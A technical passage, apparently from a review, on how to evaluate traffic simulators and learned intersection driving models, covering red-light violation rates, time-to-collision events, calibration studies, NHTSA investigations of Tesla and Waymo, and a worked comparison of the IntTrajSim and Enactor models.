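However, the method is partly circular, because it assumes that drivers obey signals and then uses the low number of violations as evidence that the signals are right. A method that labeled the light green whenever a car crossed would report no violations. Step 4 prevents that extreme by never giving green to two conflicting streams at once, but the method can still erase real violations. Under its published settings, one car crossing an otherwise empty junction at 15 m/s is enough evidence to change a recorded red to green, even if the driver ran the light. If cross traffic is moving, step 4 will probably keep the red, so the corrected data may retain violations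 that happened in front of other traffic and lose those at otherwise empty junctions.

Yan and colleagues also tested the method in SUMO, where the true signals are known. They hid 80% of the states on approaches outside the recording car's view, corrupted 5% of the observed ones, and recovered 96–98% of all states correctly. This test can't resolve the circularity, because SUMO's drivers stop at red by default. Yan and colleagues chose the method's settings from 960 combinations using the same three signal timing plans as in the test, which would tend to raise the score.

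The safest source of signal states for an evaluation is the signal controller's log, with its clock matched to the video. It's worth shifting the log by half a second in each direction to see how much a clock error of that size would change the violation count. If the signal states can only be inferred from traffic, the program should leave out the vehicle it is judging. Nobody should infer them from traffic that a learned model generates, because the model's violations would then count as evidence that the light was green.

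Incorrect signal labels also affect training. If vehicles cross on a light labeled red in 15.7% of scenes, a network trained on them could learn that the signal is a weak predictor of when to stop.

### Choosing the denominator

The red-light violation rate should be the number of violations divided by the number of vehicles that faced a red light, since only those vehicles can commit one. Dividing by all vehicles makes the rate depend on signal timing as well as driving. Suppose 1% of the vehicles that face a red light run it. If 200 of 1,000 vehicles face one, there are 2 violations, or 0.2% of all vehicles. If a shorter green makes 600 of them face one, the same behaviour produces 6 violations, or 0.6%. Dividing by kilometres is worse, because the rate then also depends on how far apart the signals are.

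The phrase "faced a red" also needs a definition. A driver stuck behind a stopped car cannot run the light. If 200 vehicles arrive on red, 60 of them have a clear path to the line and 3 run the light, the rate is 1.5% of all arrivals but 5% of those with a clear path. The second rate describes behaviour better, especially in heavy traffic, where most arrivals join a queue. Either rate works in a comparison if the evaluator uses it for both the model and real traffic.

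As with TTC events, a count of zero doesn't prove a rate of zero. Suppose 200 vehicles faced a red light and none ran it. If the true violation rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)²⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 1.5%, so 1.5% is the 95% upper bound on the rate. To show with the same confidence that a model's rate is below 3 in 1,000, an evaluator would need about 1,000 such vehicles without a violation. Both figures assume that vehicles are independent, but violations can be correlated because a model's error on one phase of one signal can send a whole platoon through the red light.

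Many researchers instead report the share of scenes with at least one violation. That share rises with the number of vehicles. If each vehicle facing a red has a 1% chance of running it, a scene with 10 such vehicles has a 10% chance of a violation, and a scene with 30 has a 26% chance. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, defend the practice because most vehicles in a scene face no signal at any given time, so dividing by all of them would make the rate misleadingly low. That is a good reason not to divide by all vehicles, but dividing by only those that faced a red solves the problem without making the rate depend on the size of the scene.

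The choice of denominator also makes human violation rates hard to compare. The 2.9% found by Yan and colleagues is a share of nine-second scenes, so it can't serve as the target for a model's rate per vehicle. Dividing it by a typical number of vehicles wouldn't fix this, because that ignores how many of them faced a red light. An evaluator who wants a human reference should measure it at the junction being simulated, with the same program and a reliable signal log.

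### Time into red

A car that crosses 0.3 s after the light turns red and one that crosses after 9 s each add one to the count, but they pose very different dangers. The program should therefore record how long the light had been red at each violation.

Signals usually hold all traffic at red for a moment before giving the next stream a green. In the simulator of Cavaleri and colleagues, this all-red period lasts 2.0 s. A 5 m car that enters a 20 m wide junction at 15 m/s, 0.3 s into red, leaves it 1.97 s into red, just before the other road gets a green. If the car enters 9 s into red, the other road has already had a green for 7 s.

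When a red-light runner hits a vehicle crossing from the side, the median time since the light turned red is about 9 s, according to work by Zimmerman and Bonneson cited by the Federal Highway Administration. They suggest that the queue on the other road has usually cleared by then, so both vehicles are travelling at close to full speed, which would explain why these crashes are so severe. Such crashes killed 1,138 people in the United States in 2007.

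Crossing early in the red can still be dangerous. Zimmerman and Bonneson found that collisions with an oncoming vehicle turning left mostly happen in the first 5 s of red. A driver waiting to turn may see the light change, assume that oncoming traffic will stop, and go.

The timing of violations within the red also helps diagnose a model. Human violations are concentrated just after the light turns red, when drivers misjudge the yellow or try to beat the red. If a model ignores the signal and vehicles arrive evenly, its violations are spread evenly across the red, so only 5% fall in the first 2 s of a 40 s red. A cluster in the last second of the red suggests that vehicles are setting off early or that the signal log runs late.

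Yan and colleagues repeated their count with cut-offs from 1 to 5 s, ignoring violations that occurred earlier in the red phase than the cut-off. The share of scenes with a violation fell as the cut-off rose, in both the original and the corrected data. Reporting counts at several cut-offs is more informative than choosing one and reduces the effect of small timing errors.

### Failure to go on green

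A model can get a low violation count by hesitating at every signal, because a stationary car can't run a red light. Evaluations should therefore report the violation rate together with a count of vehicles that stay stopped when they should go.

The first vehicle in each lane can be counted as failing to go if its path is clear but it has moved less than 1 m within, say, 5 s of its signal turning green. This excludes vehicles held up by a queue beyond the junction, by pedestrians, or by oncoming traffic with priority. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of first vehicles that got a green with a clear path. If model A runs 1% of reds and fails to go on 1% of greens, and model B runs no reds but fails to go on 30% of greens, then B avoids violations mainly by standing still.

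Learned models may stop unnecessarily because their training data can omit the reason a recorded driver stopped. Wang, Xiang and colleagues point out that a driver may brake for an obstacle that the recording car's sensors couldn't detect. A model trained on that recording may then stop where no obstacle exists. They give the example of a simulated car that slows to a halt in the middle of an open road.

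One study counts failure to go as a traffic violation, along with running a red light. A scene counts as a violation if any moving vehicle runs a red light, or if a vehicle stays stopped on its approach while its movement has a green light. The study tested four learned simulators on Waymo data, then added a network called a preference evaluator to two of them. At each step, the evaluator scores the simulator's possible next moves and shifts the choice towards those it rates as reasonable.

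| Traffic | Scenes with a signal violation |
|---|---|
| Recorded driving | 20.7% |
| GUMP | 32.7% |
| CAT-K | 36.5% |
| R1Sim | 36.6% |
| SMART | 38.8% |
| CAT-K with evaluator | 26.6% |
| SMART with evaluator | 25.9% |

The metric counts signal violations by recorded drivers in 20.7% of scenes, so that rate is a better baseline for these simulators than zero. Bad signal labels probably explain many of these violations, given what Yan and colleagues found in the same dataset. The rule itself may explain more of them because, as Wang and colleagues describe it, it makes no allowance for a driver waiting at a green light, either for the car in front to move or for a gap in oncoming traffic.

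The evaluator brings both simulators much closer to the recorded figure, but its training labels came from rules that included this one. The improvement shows that the training did what it was designed to do, but a separate test would be needed to show that the traffic is more realistic. The combined number also doesn't show whether the vehicles run fewer reds or hesitate less on green. A separate measure of red-light running alone, with a different denominator, fell from 3.5% to 2.3% for CAT-K and from 3.9% to 2.1% for SMART. Reporting the two failures separately, as rates per opportunity, would make the result much easier to interpret.

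### How regulators count

Regulators usually start from reports of individual incidents rather than from a rate. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into traffic violations by Tesla cars using Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists the sources as owners' complaints, crash reports that companies must file, and media reports. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) identifies 44 of the reports.

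According to Carrier Management (2025), NHTSA was reviewing 58 reports of violations of all kinds, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the reports, a Tesla approached a red light, drove into the junction and crashed with other vehicles. NHTSA estimates that the investigation covers 2,882,566 cars, which is the number equipped with the system. Dividing six by that number does not measure how often the system runs red lights. That would require the number of red lights it encountered, which nobody has published.

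The reports are also a biased sample. A crash is more likely to reach the agency than an uneventful violation at night, and a driver who brakes in time prevents the violation. Someone with access to the car's logs should count those interventions separately, since the system would have run the light without them. The reports are still enough for NHTSA's purpose, which *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) describes as assessing whether the system can detect traffic signals, signs and lane markings and respond appropriately. A few well-documented failures can reveal a defect even if its frequency is unknown.

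Text searches are a slow way to find traffic violations in a company's own records. Tesla searched for words people might use to describe a violation, and most of the records it found were unrelated. In January 2026 it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, and NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for that part of Tesla's response to 23 February. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* later listed the red-light investigation as still active.

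A program that checks only the signals at junctions would miss cars that drive past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began examining 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because Waymo's cars had done this. The company had issued a software fix.

NHTSA compares incidents before and after Waymo's software fix. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* reports that most of the incidents came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the new software was fully deployed. That is strong evidence that the fix was incomplete, but it doesn't show that the cars got worse. If the cars met three times as many stopped buses after the fix and illegally passed twice as many, their violation rate would have fallen by a third.

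## Why matching speed and travel time does not show that interactions are right

Even a perfect match to the speed and travel-time distributions doesn't show that a model's vehicles interact realistically, because neither distribution includes where vehicles are relative to each other. Speeds and travel times are easier to collect than TTC, which requires a tracked position for every vehicle.

### One vehicle at a time

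A travel-time distribution is built only from how long each trip lasted. It would be the same if each vehicle had made its trip through the junction on a different day. TTC depends on the positions and speeds of two vehicles at the same moment, which the distribution does not contain.

Suppose a snapshot of one lane shows 100 cars with 20 m gaps, half travelling at 10 m/s and half at 15 m/s. If slow and fast cars alternate, with a slow car in front, each of the 50 fast cars is closing on a slower one and has a TTC of 4 s. If all the fast cars are at the front, no car is closing on the one ahead, so none has a finite TTC. The speed distribution is the same in both cases.

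In mathematical terms, let f(v_F, v_L, g) be the joint distribution of the follower's speed, the leader's speed and the gap. The distribution of followers' speeds is

f(v_F) = ∫∫ f(v_F, v_L, g) dv_L dg.

The integral discards how the follower's speed v_F relates to the gap g and the leader's speed v_L, and TTC = g/(v_F − v_L) depends on that relation. Infinitely many joint distributions of these three quantities give the same f(v_F).

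Matching traffic volume as well adds little evidence that interactions are right. At 600 vehicles an hour, one vehicle passes every 6 s on average, whether the vehicles are evenly spaced or travel in pairs 1 s apart with 11 s between one pair and the next.

### Delaying one car by three seconds

Two cars, each 5 m long and 2 m wide, drive at 10 m/s on perpendicular paths. Each takes 0.7 s to clear the square where the paths cross. The first car enters the square at 10.0 s and leaves at 10.7 s. The second enters at 13.7 s, so the post-encroachment time (PET) is a comfortable 3 s.

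If the first car starts its trip 3 s later and nothing else changes, its speed at every point and its travel time stay the same. But it leaves the square at the instant the second car enters, so PET is zero and their corners touch. If the delay is between 3.0 and 4.4 s, both cars are in the square at once and collide.

The KL divergences for speed and travel time are exactly zero in every version, so neither more data nor finer bins would reveal the collision. The same delay can also create a red-light violation. A car that crossed the stop line 1 s before the signal turned red now crosses it 2 s after.

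The same construction works on a whole recording. Suppose two roads cross, each carrying 600 vehicles an hour at 10 m/s, and a program gives every vehicle a random start time but leaves its trip otherwise unchanged. About 21% of the vehicles would then be in the square where the roads cross at the same time as a vehicle from the other road. An evaluator can test a metric by computing it before and after this shuffle. If the value stays the same, the metric can't detect errors in how vehicles interact.

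### Why near misses barely change the totals

Unlike shuffled cars, cars in a working simulator react to each other, so a near miss usually changes their speeds and travel times, but only slightly.

A car that stops 2 m too far forward at a red light has 2 m less to travel when the signal turns green. If it then drives off normally and reaches 10 m/s, it finishes a 28 s trip 0.2 s early. If every trip were 0.2 s shorter, only about 4% of vehicles would move into a neighbouring bin in a histogram with 5 s bins, and most bins would gain nearly as many vehicles as they lost.

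The same 2 m has a much larger effect on the interaction with the car ahead. A car approaching a queue at 4 m/s with a 5 m gap has a TTC of 1.25 s. Moving it 2 m forward cuts the gap to 3 m and the TTC to 0.75 s. If the car should have stopped 2 m behind the queue, the same shift leaves it touching the last car.

A traffic signal can completely hide a braking error from travel time measurements. A car that brakes from 15 m/s at 3 m/s² needs 5 s and 37.5 m to stop. A car that brakes later, at 6 m/s², covers the same 37.5 m in 3.75 s and then waits 1.25 s longer for the green, so both have the same travel time. But if each stops 2 m behind a stationary vehicle, the minimum TTC is 1.15 s for the first car and 0.82 s for the second. The speed distribution changes only slightly. The late braker spends 2.5 s of its trip at different speeds, so if one car in 20 brakes late on a 28 s trip, less than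 half a percent of all recorded speeds are affected.

Rare events also have little effect on an average. Suppose a driver brakes from 15 m/s to 9 m/s in one second to avoid a collision, then takes 3 s to regain speed. This adds 0.8 s to the trip. If 1% of real drivers have to do this and 5% of the model's drivers do, the extra braking raises the model's average travel time by 0.03 s. With 1,000 vehicles whose travel times have a standard deviation of 10 s, the average has a standard error of 0.3 s, ten times the difference.

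Errors of opposite sign can cancel. If half the drivers finish 2 s early and half finish 2 s late, the average is right, though the travel-time distribution would show the problem. Errors within a queue are harder to find. Suppose that on the street, the first car in a queue crosses the line 2 s after green and another follows every 2 s. In the model, the first crosses after 3.8 s and another follows every 1.8 s. The tenth car crosses at 20 s in both cases, so a count of vehicles per green is correct even though the time between cars is 10% too short.

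### What calibration to speed and volume does to driving behaviour

Engineers routinely calibrate rule-based microsimulators by adjusting the driver parameters until the output resembles measured traffic. The Texas Department of Transportation's *13.5 Calibration* describes the aim as reproducing congestion patterns, including how congestion forms and clears. It calls for data from one representative day and one run with a single random seed. One run may be enough to judge congestion, but it is not enough to count TTC events reliably, because the counts can vary widely between runs.

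The most direct test of this practice is FHWA's *Trajectory Investigation for Enhanced Calibration of Microsimulation Models* (2021), a Federal Highway Administration study of four congested freeways. Researchers filmed traffic from drones at three sites and from a helicopter at the fourth, on I-75 in Florida. For each site they started with a benchmark model that had the right demand but default driver behaviour, and then calibrated the behaviour in several ways:

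- **Traditional calibration** matched the speed and number of vehicles in each lane.
- **Trajectory calibration** matched individual vehicles' lane numbers and headways, the spacing between one vehicle and the next.
- **Hybrid calibration** gave the two sets of measures equal weight.

The table shows how much each method reduced the error in lanes and headways relative to the benchmark, on trajectories not used for calibration. Negative values mean the error increased.

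| Freeway | Traditional | Trajectory | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-95, Virginia | −12% | +9% | +6% |
| I-75, Florida | +7% | +42% | +52% |
| I-270, Maryland | +3% | +10% | +3% |
| I-15, California | +1% | +14% | +9% |

Traditional calibration improved the match to speed and volume at all four sites, by 7–25%. On I-95, it also made lanes and headways less realistic than they were under the default settings. The same happened on I-15, on the data used for calibration. Tuning a model to aggregate measures can therefore make its driving behaviour worse, presumably because the search settles on an unrealistic following distance that offsets some other error in the flow.

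FHWA measured headways, which involve two vehicles but leave out closing speed, so the results don't show what happened to TTC. The validation data were also not fully held out. The first validation attempt failed in every case study, and on I-15 the trajectory-calibrated model did 7% worse than the benchmark. The researchers found that the calibration and validation sets contained very different mixes of trajectories and corrected this. The correction was reasonable, but they made it after seeing the result.

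Trajectory calibration worsened the match to speed and volume by 5–14% at the three drone sites. On I-75 it improved that match by 20%, close to the 25% from traditional calibration. FHWA suggests that longer trajectories explain the difference, since the helicopter on I-75 followed vehicles for 1.2 miles and each drone for only 800 feet. That is plausible, because complete trajectories determine every aggregate measure, but with only one helicopter site, we can't separate the effect of trajectory length from that of other differences between I-75 and the drone sites.

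Hybrid calibration improved both kinds of measure at every site, and its match to speed and volume was only 1–8% worse than that of traditional calibration.

Results from ordinary city junctions support the same conclusion. *Integrating LiDAR Sensor Data into Microsimulation Model Calibration for Proactive Safety Analysis* (Igene, Luo and colleagues, 2024) modelled six signalised intersections in Lubbock, Texas. With default driver settings, the simulated volumes were 91.6–99.7% accurate, but mean speeds were only 69.2–88.5% accurate. Volume is a weak test because the modeller sets how many vehicles enter the simulation, and most of them get through unless the junction is overloaded.

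Calibrating the second version to volume and mean speed raised the accuracy of its mean speed to 75.4–92.3%. A third version, which also had to match lane use and the distributions of headway, speed and acceleration, reached 80.8–97.4%. Adding those measures did not appear to make the aggregates less accurate. It's odd that the third version did better on mean speed than the second, which was fitted only to the aggregates. The search for the second version's settings probably missed better ones.

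Xu, Sha and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Safety Calibration in Stochastic Traffic Simulation Models for Freeways*, had no trajectories for the 6.6 km of freeway they simulated, so they compared hard braking in the model with a year of weekday crash records. Calibrating to volume and speed improved the match by 2.5%, and calibrating to volume, speed and this safety measure improved it by 15.4%. They also report a 24% improvement on a second hour of data, but the errors printed with their plots for that hour fall only from 0.43 to 0.40, or about 7%, and calibrating to volume and speed alone already lowered the error to 0.41. This is weak evidence that the safety measure helped outside the calibration hour.

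The learned simulator in *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections* also produces speeds and travel times close to the reference, but close-range TTC remains its main unsolved problem.

### Calibrating to observed conflicts

Aggregates don't determine interactions, so several research groups have calibrated microsimulators to conflicts observed on the street. Essa (2015), in *Calibration and validation of traffic microsimulation models for safety evaluation*, applied the usual two-stage procedure to signalised intersections in VISSIM and PARAMICS, using computer vision to extract rear-end conflicts from video. Essa first corrected the average delay, which in VISSIM involved matching drivers' desired speeds and the pattern of vehicle arrivals. Essa then identified the parameters with the largest effect on simulated conflicts and tuned them with a genetic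 algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best settings found so far.

After both stages, simulated and observed conflicts correlated well in both programs, especially at higher TTC thresholds. But maps showed major differences between where simulated and observed conflicts occurred. Essa concludes that neither program reproduces the process that causes real conflicts.

The better correlation at high thresholds may reflect queues, since conflict counts at those thresholds depend mostly on how many cars had to stop. A simulator with the right volumes and signal timings will get that number roughly right however its drivers behave. Correlation also ignores scale. If three periods have 10, 20 and 30 simulated conflicts but 40, 80 and 120 real ones, the correlation is perfect even though the simulator produces only a quarter of the real conflicts.

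Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying if VISSIM simulation model and SSAM provide reasonable estimates*, give results by type of conflict. They collected 80 hours of data at ten signalised intersections, and a two-stage calibration improved the fit between simulated and observed conflicts. They then used regression to predict the observed count from the simulated one. The average percentage errors were:

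| Conflict type | Error of predicted count |
|---|---|
| All conflicts | 18% |
| Rear-end | 20% |
| Crossing | 31% |
| Lane-change | 38% |

These errors remain after the regression corrected for any consistent over- or undercounting, so the raw simulated counts could be much further off. The total is more accurate than the count for any one type, as expected if errors in different types partly cancel. Huang and colleagues also found that simulated conflicts were poor indicators of those caused by unexpected manoeuvres, such as illegal lane changes. A search can only adjust behaviour that the simulator's rules include, so if simulated drivers never change lane illegally, no parameter setting will produce the conflicts that result.

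*LiDAR-Driven Calibration of Microscopic Traffic Simulation for Balancing Operational Efficiency* (2025) compares calibrating a signalised corridor to speed and travel time, to conflicts and PET, and to both. Including the safety measures brought the conflict patterns closer to those observed. Some changes, such as adjusting the distance between stationary vehicles, did little harm to speed and travel time. But calibrating to safety alone gave a substantially different minimum following distance and less efficient flow. The thesis also stresses how often, and for how long, simulated drivers stop paying attention. A lapse that doesn't cause a collision adds almost nothing to travel time, so calibrating to aggregate measures provides little information about how frequent or long these lapses should be.

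One set of parameters can match both kinds of measure reasonably well. Sha, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Stochastic Traffic Simulation Models for Safety and Operational Measures*, used SUMO to simulate 1.6 miles of Flatbush Avenue in Brooklyn during the morning peak. They minimised a single error,

L = w₁E_V + w₂E_T + w₃D_KL,

where E_V and E_T are the percentage errors in volume and travel time, and D_KL is the KL divergence between the simulated and observed distributions of conflicts by TTC. They scaled the three terms to similar sizes and weighted them equally. The search adjusted 17 parameters. At each step it nudged all of them at once in a random combination of directions, ran the simulation, did the same with the opposite nudge, and used the difference in error to decide where to move next. This takes only two simulations per step, however many parameters there are.

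The calibrated model met all four of the FHWA's criteria for travel time, and its volumes were off by 11% on average. The KL divergence for conflicts averaged 0.022 across seven approaches, which means the mix of mild and severe conflicts matched closely, but this measure doesn't check the number of conflicts. Sha and colleagues also give no result for a model calibrated without the conflict term, so their study doesn't show how much that term contributed.

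Whether calibrated settings carry over to another site depends on how similar the driving is. Essa found that parameters tuned at one location generally worked better at another than the defaults did. That is a weak standard, but an evaluator with no local video could use such parameters instead of the defaults. *A comparison between simulated and field-measured conflicts for safety assessment* (Guo, Essa and colleagues, 2019) repeated the two-stage procedure at two intersections in Brisbane, Australia. It also found that simulated conflicts correlated well with measured ones but occurred in the wrong locations, and its calibrated parameters differed considerably from those for Canada and China. Settings from another country therefore need to be checked against local conflicts.

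The total number of conflicts is an aggregate measure, like speed and travel time, so a simulator can match it and still put the conflicts in the wrong places. An engineer who used such a simulator to test whether moving a stop line or adding a turning lane would make a junction safer could reach the wrong conclusion.

### When to check which measure

Aggregate agreement matters most for many purposes. An engineer choosing between two signal plans needs to know how many vehicles get through and how long they wait. If the model gets both right, and continues to do so when the signal timing changes, unrealistic TTC values may not affect the decision. But calibration to aggregates does not guarantee that a model will stay accurate when conditions change. FHWA describes an earlier comparison in which six models, all well calibrated to aggregates, made very different predictions for future traffic.

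Aggregate errors also distort conflict counts. The formula St-Aubin fitted to roundabout merging zones gives 21% more pairs of vehicles present together when traffic rises from 1,000 to 1,100 vehicles an hour. A model with 10% too much traffic could therefore produce about a fifth too many TTC events even if it simulated each pair perfectly. Speed errors change TTC as well. A car 30 m from a stationary queue has a TTC of 2 s at 15 m/s but 2.5 s at 12 m/s. It makes sense to correct volumes and speeds first, as the two-stage studies did, because otherwise the search may distort driver behaviour to compensate for errors in them.

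| Question | Suitable check | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How much traffic gets through, and with what delay? | Volume, queue length, travel time | How closely vehicles follow or cross |
| Do drivers choose realistic speeds? | Speed distribution at each point on the approach | Whether fast cars are behind slow ones |
| Do drivers keep realistic distances? | Time gaps between followers and leaders | How quickly the gaps are closing |
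| Do vehicles come as close to colliding as real ones? | TTC event rates at several thresholds, and PET where paths cross | Where the conflicts occur and what causes them |
| Do conflicts occur in the right places? | Map of conflicts by type | What makes drivers get into them |
| Do drivers obey signals? | Violations per vehicle that faced a red | Whether vehicles avoid each other |

For vehicles in the same lane, an evaluator can learn more by plotting gap against closing speed for every follower-leader pair, once for real traffic and once for the model. All points with the same TTC lie on a straight line through the origin, so one plot covers every threshold. The plot also separates encounters that have the same TTC but different closing speeds, such as a car creeping forward in a queue and a car whose driver has noticed the queue too late.

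## A worked comparison on learned intersection simulators

In 2025 and 2026, a group at the University of Florida tested several learned traffic models at one intersection. They reported each model's red-light violations, TTC events, and accuracy on speed and travel time. One model reproduced travel times about as closely as a second run of the reference simulator would have, but its vehicles committed 199 red-light violations.

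### The test

The junction is West University Avenue at NW 17th Street in Gainesville, next to the university campus. Vehicles arrive from the west, south and east, and the road to the north is exit-only. The group modelled the junction in SUMO, with signal timing similar to the real junction's, and simulated traffic at ten steps a second. They trained the first models on 36 hours of this simulated traffic and the later ones on six hours.

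During a test, SUMO controls the arrivals and the signals, and drives each vehicle for its first 2 s. The network then drives the vehicle in closed loop until it leaves. A run lasts 4,000 s and involves 1,026 vehicles, with about seven present at a time. The reference is traffic driven entirely by SUMO.

The 4,000 s run is long for a closed-loop test, but no vehicle stays in it for nearly that long. The average trip in SUMO takes 28 s, and every new vehicle starts with 2 s of correct driving, so a position error has less than half a minute to build up on a typical trip. An error can outlast the trip only by affecting other vehicles, for instance when a car stops in the wrong place and holds up the queue behind it.

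### IntTrajSim and Enactor

*IntTrajSim* (Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) introduced the network that later served as the baseline. For each vehicle, the network takes in its recent motion, the two nearest vehicles ahead in its lane, the next 24 m of lane centre line, and the position and colour of its signal. It outputs a probability distribution over the vehicle's path for the next 2 s, and the simulation uses only the first step.

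The group restricted each vehicle's view to its own lane to make the predictions less noisy, since SUMO's car-following rule uses little information from outside that lane. But the restriction also means that a driver turning left at a junction cannot see the oncoming traffic.

Enactor, the later model, takes into account up to ten neighbours within 50 m. It represents positions by distance and angle from the centre of the junction, which suits curved paths. It is also trained partly on its own predictions, which exposes it to its own errors before testing.

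The group saw that vehicles driven by the first version of Enactor began to brake at the right time but stopped too far forward, past the stop line or the rear of the car ahead. They therefore added one input, the position of the rear bumper of the vehicle ahead, and reported results with and without it.

IntTrajSim also has two versions. The raw version uses the network's predictions unchanged, while the post-processed version adds a step that is supposed to enforce the stop line.

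### Better aggregates, more close approaches

These are the results at the first site, with TTC events counted below 1 s:

| Driver | Travel-time KL | Speed KL | Red-light violations | TTC events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO (reference) | – | – | 0 | 32 |
| IntTrajSim, raw | 0.289 | 0.132 | 175 | 258 |
| IntTrajSim, post-processed | 0.040 | 0.011 | 169 | 378 |
| Enactor without rear-bumper input | 0.0019 | 0.0024 | 199 | 577 |
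| Enactor with rear-bumper input | 0.0009 | 0.0063 | 5 | 366 |

From the first learned model to the third, travel-time divergence falls about 150-fold and speed divergence 55-fold, while TTC events more than double. Anyone choosing among these three by KL divergence would pick the one with the most violations and TTC events.

A travel-time divergence of 0.0019 is about as low as such a test can measure. If travel times were independent and normally distributed, two SUMO runs of 1,026 vehicles each would diverge by about 0.002 on average. So Enactor without the extra input was practically indistinguishable from SUMO on travel time, and the further drop to 0.0009 means very little.

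With the rear-bumper input, violations almost disappear, although the speed divergence more than doubles. TTC events fall too, but only to 366, 11 times SUMO's count. The baseline had 378 events, and chance could easily produce a difference of 12 between counts of that size, although *Enactor* lists TTC among the measures on which the final model beats the baseline.

The same paper suggests that Enactor without the input had more TTC events than IntTrajSim partly because it lacked the post-processing step. However, the group later reported that IntTrajSim had 258 events without post-processing, fewer than with it, which is evidence against this explanation.

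### How much of the rise is exposure

The models' vehicles spend very different amounts of time in the scene, and the papers don't correct for this. The rates below are recalculated from the published figures, with exposure in vehicle-seconds equal to 1,026 times the mean travel time.

| Driver | Mean travel time | TTC events per 100 vehicles | TTC events per 1,000 vehicle-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
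| SUMO | 28.2 s | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| IntTrajSim, raw | 16.3 s | 25.1 | 15.4 |
| IntTrajSim, post-processed | 23.9 s | 36.8 | 15.4 |
| Enactor without rear-bumper input | 27.2 s | 56.2 | 20.6 |
| Enactor with rear-bumper input | 28.8 s | 35.7 | 12.4 |

Post-processing kept IntTrajSim's vehicles in the scene 47% longer, and TTC events also rose by 47%, from 258 to 378. The extra time is enough to explain the increase without any change in how dangerously the vehicles drive.

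The exact match is partly luck, because the result changes with the denominator. The average vehicle covers about 78 m in both versions, so events per kilometre rose by 47%. The number of vehicle pairs present at once grows roughly with the square of the time each vehicle stays, so events per pair-second fell by about a third. These totals can't show whether post-processing made the driving better or worse.

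Exposure explains much less of the next rise, from 378 to 577. Vehicles stayed only 14% longer, and the rate per vehicle-second went up by a third.

TTC events are about 11 times as frequent in the final Enactor as in SUMO whether the evaluator divides by vehicles, vehicle-seconds or pairs, because Enactor's trips are only 2% longer.

### Where the events happen

Ranjan and colleagues list IntTrajSim's results by lane and turning movement, for the version with 169 violations. Adding them up by direction of travel gives a very uneven picture:

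| Direction | Vehicles | Red-light violations | TTC events | SUMO's TTC events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastbound | 319 | 1 | 254 | 16 |
| Northbound | 359 | 0 | 65 | 0 |
| Westbound | 348 | 168 | 59 | 16 |

Almost half of the westbound vehicles ran the light, but only one of the other 678 did, so the overall rate of 16% doesn't represent either group. The network learned to obey the signal on every approach except the westbound one. Ranjan and colleagues suspect the problem is in the decoder, which turns the encoded scene into a predicted path, but they didn't test this.

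Of the 168 westbound violations, 69 were right turns on red, which the study forbids. Many American junctions allow these turns after a stop. That rule could lower the total to as few as 100, but probably wouldn't, because the vehicles don't seem to have stopped. The group's previous model also had 69 violations among the same 106 right-turning vehicles, which would happen if 69 of them arrived on red and neither network reacted to the signal.

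Two thirds of the TTC events were eastbound, where almost every vehicle obeyed the signal. The westbound approach may have had so few because vehicles that drive through a red light don't form a queue for others to run into. All 26 vehicles that moved backwards for more than a second were also eastbound, and a car that rolls back towards its follower can cause a TTC event by itself.

SUMO's 32 events are 16 for westbound vehicles turning left and 16 for eastbound vehicles going straight. Those two movements cross, and the equal numbers suggest that SUMO logged 16 encounters twice, once for each vehicle. Removing the duplicates wouldn't narrow the gap to the learned models, because their encounters can also be counted at most twice. The final Enactor would still have at least 11 times as many events as SUMO.

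The left-turning vehicles also show that another of the group's measures has the wrong target. It counts vehicles that stay at or below 8 km/h for at least 2 s in the middle of the junction. In the first study, Ranjan and colleagues treated every such stop as a fault, reasoning that the simulation contained no conflicting movements. But 44 vehicles in the SUMO reference stopped this way, all of them westbound and turning left, presumably while waiting for a gap in the eastbound traffic.

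A realistic model should therefore have about 44 of these stops. Post-processed IntTrajSim had one, on a different approach. Ranjan and colleagues describe this result as comparable to SUMO, but it probably means that the left-turners didn't yield, which is expected when the network has no information about oncoming vehicles. The final Enactor had 16.

### Two earlier models with the same totals

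The first study compared two models. Both received the signal state, and the second also received the vehicle's position relative to fixed points in the junction. Their totals were almost the same. The first model had 156 red-light violations and 1,041 encounters with a time-to-collision below 4 s, and the second had 152 and 1,047.

The two models drove quite differently. All 152 of the second model's violations were westbound, compared with 22 of the first model's 156. Eastbound encounters rose from 166 to 399, while northbound ones fell from 585 to 448. An evaluator who saw only the totals would conclude that the extra input had changed only the number of stops in the middle of the junction, which fell from 47 to one.

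The group later rescored the second model at 1 s and found 604 events. The approach with the most encounters changed from northbound at 4 s (448, against 399 eastbound) to eastbound at 1 s (306, against 175 northbound).

Of the encounters below 4 s, 58% were also below 1 s. Ordinary queuing would give a much lower share, which suggests that vehicles were stopping too close.

### Stopping a metre too far forward

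A small error in stopping position could produce hundreds of TTC events. A car that brakes steadily at 3 m/s² and stops 2.5 m behind a stationary one, SUMO's default clearance, has a lowest TTC of 1.29 s, so the stop doesn't count as an event at a 1 s threshold. If the car stops 1 m further forward, its lowest TTC is 1.0 s. If a network's vehicles stop slightly more than 1 m too far forward, most queue stops could become TTC events with no visible effect on travel time.

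This fits what the group saw when they watched Enactor drive. A network that receives a single point for each neighbouring vehicle has to infer where that vehicle ends, but the rear-bumper input provides this position directly. Adding the input cut the rate of TTC events by 40%. *Enactor* attributes the remaining excess at the second site to vehicles that occasionally fail to slow down enough before they reach the vehicle ahead.

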